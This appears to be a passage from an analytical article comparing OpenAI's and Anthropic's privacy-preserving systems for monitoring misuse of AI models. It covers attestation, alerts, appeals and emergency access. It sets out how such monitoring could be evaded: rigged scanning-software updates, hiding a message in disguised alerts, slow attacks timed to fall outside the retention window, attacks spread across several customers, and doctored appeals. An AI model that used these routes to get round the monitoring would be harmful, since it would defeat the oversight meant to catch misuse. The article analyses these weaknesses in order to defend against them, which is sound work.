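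Anthropic's temporary arrangement is harder to reconcile with its August report. Until the new system is ready for them, eligible customers can use Claude Fable 5 and its two successors with zero data retention in their internal applications. Anthropic still runs its real-time classifiers on this traffic, but it has no stored chats to search for longer patterns. Either keeping chats for 30 days was less essential than Anthropic had said, or it accepted some extra risk for customers it trusted.

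The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) that OpenAI began introducing Private Safety Processing in September. Anthropic opened a public beta of its system on 23 November. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a few customers were testing another product, Private Inference, which is meant to hide chats from OpenAI even while its models process them.

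### From a chat to an alert

Suppose the insurer from the earlier example uses Private Safety Processing. After the model answers a request, the prompt and reply go into storage that the insurer controls. Software checks related interactions together for suspicious patterns. If it finds one, the insurer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only the alert's category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. The insurer can investigate using its own records and can show OpenAI the relevant chats if it wants to appeal.

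Anthropic's version works in much the same way.

| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the chats are | The customer's storage, or OpenAI's servers in encrypted form | The customer's cloud storage |
| What the customer gets | A full alert | The type of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged chats |
| What the AI company gets | The category and severity | An alert and other monitoring data, without the chats |

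For customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud provider runs the monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). The customer's security team reads the flagged chats and reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*.

OpenAI keeps human review as a fallback. A 23 November copy of its API documentation describes an option called Safety Retention, which OpenAI can impose on a customer when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It must first notify the customer in writing. Its staff may then read chats that its classifiers flag.

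### Confidential computing

Even when stored chats are encrypted, the software that scans them has to decrypt them first. On an ordinary server, an administrator could then read the text in memory or change the software to save a copy. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor runs the program in an isolated area and encrypts the memory it uses, so that even someone with full control of the server can't read it.

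The customer also needs to know which program is running there, and remote attestation provides the evidence:

1. The processor computes a hash of the program it has loaded, called a measurement.
2. It signs the measurement with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
3. The customer's key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved programs.
4. If they match, the key service releases the decryption key to that program only.

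If an engineer adds one line of code that copies chats into a debug log, the measurement changes and the key service does not release the key.

The measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that it is harmless. If the approved version already contained the engineer's line, every check would pass. So someone the customer trusts has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the approved measurement. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that users also have to trust the hardware manufacturer and the abuse monitoring systems, so the protection is weaker than end-to-end encryption.

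OpenAI is using confidential computing for Private Inference, according to iXBT. OpenAI didn't mention the technique in its August post on Private Safety Processing, nor did Anthropic in its September announcement. Without attestation, customers have to trust the provider's description of what the scanning software does.

### Which risks go away

If reviewers at the AI company can't display users' chats, they can't photograph them, sell them or look up those of an ex-partner. Someone who steals a staff account gets only a list of alerts. The company also has less to give a court. OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats in the New York Times copyright case, but it couldn't have handed over readable text if it hadn't held any. A court could still seek the chats from the customer.

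Software updates are probably the largest remaining risk at the AI company. Attackers keep changing their methods, so the scanning software needs frequent updates, and each one produces a new measurement. If the customer's key service approves new versions automatically, an engineer who can secretly add a line of code to an update can read everything. If the customer inspects each version first, it may spend a week without protection against a new kind of attack. The company could publish every measurement in a log that outsiders can check, so it couldn't quietly give one customer a special version. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems in *Improving Safety with Privacy*.

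Encryption keys need to be handled with the same care. OpenAI said in August that customers would control the keys to any chats stored on its servers. In its November documentation for what appears to be the same option, Private Retention, OpenAI says only that it encrypts the chats, and it allows human review where the law requires it. If OpenAI can do this review without the customer's help, it must have some way of getting a key.

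The risk from the customer's own administrators may grow. A reviewer at OpenAI or Anthropic almost never knows the user, but the insurer's security analyst may know him personally. Suppose an employee asks Claude how to report his manager for harassment, and a classifier mistakes the description for a threat. The chat then goes to people who know the manager and may report to her. Customers now have to staff the alert queue themselves, according to Help Net Security. The insurer also needs its own case rule, conflict checks and tamper-evident log, and a small company may have only one administrator to run them all.

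An alert can also reveal too much. With ten categories and four levels of severity, there are 40 possible alerts, so each carries at most log₂ 40 = 5.3 bits of information. A dishonest engineer who rigged the software to send out a 500-character message in disguised alerts, at 8 bits a character, would need

4,000 ÷ 5.3 = about 750 alerts,

which somebody ought to notice. But if the alert had a free-text field for "details", a single alert could contain the whole message, and even honest software might quote the user there. Short alerts can be revealing as well. "Suicide risk, high" from the account of a therapist with three patients says a good deal about one of them.

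### Claims without an outside test

Anthropic says that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards gives customers "complete privacy", which is too strong a claim for a system that stores chats for 30 days and sends Anthropic an alert about some of them. Anthropic also says the system is state of the art at preventing misuse. That may be true, but the company's announcement includes no detection rate to support it. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe evaluated the system before the beta, according to Abdullahi. All three are customers, and Salesforce and Stripe also endorsed it or helped to design it, so this wasn't an independent test.

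OpenAI's central claim is that its software can follow patterns across chats while none of its staff can read them. Outsiders could not check this claim when OpenAI made it in August, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its November documentation refers customers to an appendix of that paper. Anthropic also has a white paper, on the threats and privacy controls behind its June retention rule. Experts can use such papers to look for flaws in a design, but the papers are the companies' own accounts, and the running systems may differ from what they describe.

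An outside tester could check the claims about both detection and privacy. To measure detection, the tester could spread invented attacks over many sessions and count how many of the attacks trigger an alert. To test privacy, the tester could put decoy chats in a customer's storage and pay skilled staff at the AI company to try to retrieve them.

The first test should include slow attacks. Anthropic said in September that its software examines a "rolling window" of traffic, but did not give the window's length. It had never explained why it chose 30 days. If the window is 30 days, an attacker who takes one step every 31 days will never have two steps in it.

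The test should also include an attack spread over several customers. Anthropic's argument for holding the data itself is strongest for this kind of attack, because it can in principle compare accounts at different companies. If each company's chats are in its own storage, software that scans one store at a time can't detect that five stolen accounts at five companies are each doing a fifth of the same job. The provider could compare the alerts, but only if each part looks suspicious enough to trigger one.

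### A false alarm about arson

Suppose the software flags the insurer's arson summary from the earlier example. In ordinary safety review, a reviewer would read a few messages, see the claim number and close the case, but with Private Safety Processing, OpenAI would instead see something like "violence, high".

The insurer's analyst can clear this up quickly, and she may be a better judge than OpenAI's reviewer. She knows that the company handles fire claims, and she can ask the colleague who wrote the prompt. Her advantage would be even greater in cases where someone uses a stolen password or an AI agent exceeds its instructions, because only the insurer knows what it authorised. Anthropic gave both as reasons for monitoring, so the customer is the right reviewer for a good share of the threats Anthropic describes.

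This arrangement works poorly when the customer is the attacker. He can call every alert a false alarm, and an alert that identifies the flagged chats also shows him which part of his method to change. Both companies limit their systems to eligible customers. That should keep out most criminals who sign up under a false name, but not a dishonest employee who handles the alerts at a reputable firm.

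Appeals have a similar weakness. A customer who shares chats can leave out the bad ones or edit them. The provider could detect this by keeping a numbered hash of each message, made with a random number that the customer stores. If the customer then submits messages 1 to 9 and 11 to 20, or changes a word, the provider will know. The provider still needs someone to read what the customer submits, so the insurer has to give up some of the privacy it was paying for to win an appeal. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false positives.

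Correcting the classifier may be the most expensive loss. At the invented company, reviewers judge 2,400 flagged chats a day, and each decision tells the engineers whether the classifier was right. Suppose 240 of the chats show real misuse and 2,160 are false alarms. Without reviewers, the company hears only from users who complain. If 5 percent of the wrongly flagged users complain, and half of the misusers falsely do the same, it receives

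2,160 × 0.05 = 108 honest complaints and

240 × 0.5 = 120 dishonest ones.

More than half of the complaints come from misusers, and a classifier trained on them would learn to let attacks through.

Anthropic accepts that human review of flags helps confirm misuse and clear false alarms. It also promises not to train classifiers on chats in the new system. Corrections to the classifiers therefore have to come from invented examples, from customers who volunteer their chats, or from users whose chats staff can still read. Invented examples can work well for finding attacks that a classifier misses. Anthropic's safety roadmap reports that an automated attacker matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons on the company's biological weapons classifiers. But that test measured missed attacks, so it wouldn't show whether a classifier keeps wrongly flagging insurers.

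### A threat to someone's life

Suppose a counselling service builds its app on OpenAI's models, and a user writes that he is outside his ex-wife's house with a knife. OpenAI receives an alert marked "violence, high", but a novelist's draft could trigger the same alert. OpenAI notifies the police only when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk. It can't judge that from those two words, and it doesn't know what street the man is on.

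The counselling service can read the message and may know who the user is, but it needs someone awake to respond, and a firm with six employees probably doesn't have that. OpenAI's August post doesn't cover this situation. If one in 50 such alerts were real, calling the police about every alert would produce 49 mistaken calls for each correct one, even if the company knew where to send the police.

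A narrow form of emergency "break-glass" access would help. The service could agree in advance that if none of its staff answers a top-severity alert within ten minutes, its key-management system will release the key for that one chat to two reviewers at the AI company and log the release. This would let the AI company's staff read a few chats again, but that seems worth it, and customers whose own staff are on call all night could decline.

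### Suspected child abuse images and consumer accounts

OpenAI's staff still look at one kind of content under every option, including zero data retention. If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in an image that a customer submits, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review. US law requires OpenAI to report such material when it is apparent. A stranger could therefore examine a photograph of a child's rash that a clinic uploaded. But without manual review, a classifier's mistake could lead to a report about the child's parents, which would be much worse. Staff who review these images need the same narrow access and logging as other reviewers.

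Neither system covers people with ordinary consumer accounts. OpenAI's excludes its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and Anthropic's is for organisations.

Extending this design to consumer plans would take more than giving each user a key. The design relies on the customer to review what its users do, and on a consumer plan the user is the customer. If a user were planning an attack, only that user would receive the details of the resulting alert.

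For consumer chats, the company could instead use software so that staff read fewer of them. Anthropic aims to have a system by 1 January 2027 that investigates attacks with "minimal or no human involvement", starting with cyberattacks on some of its products. Suppose the invented company used a second automated check that cleared 80 percent of its 2,400 daily flagged chats. Reviewers would read the other 480, plus a random 5 percent of the 1,920 cleared chats to look for mistakes. That makes 576 chats a day, about a quarter of the original number. If the software wrongly cleared 1 percent of the 240 daily real cases, it would miss 2.4 a day, or 600 in a year of 250 working days. The random sample would include about 30 of those.
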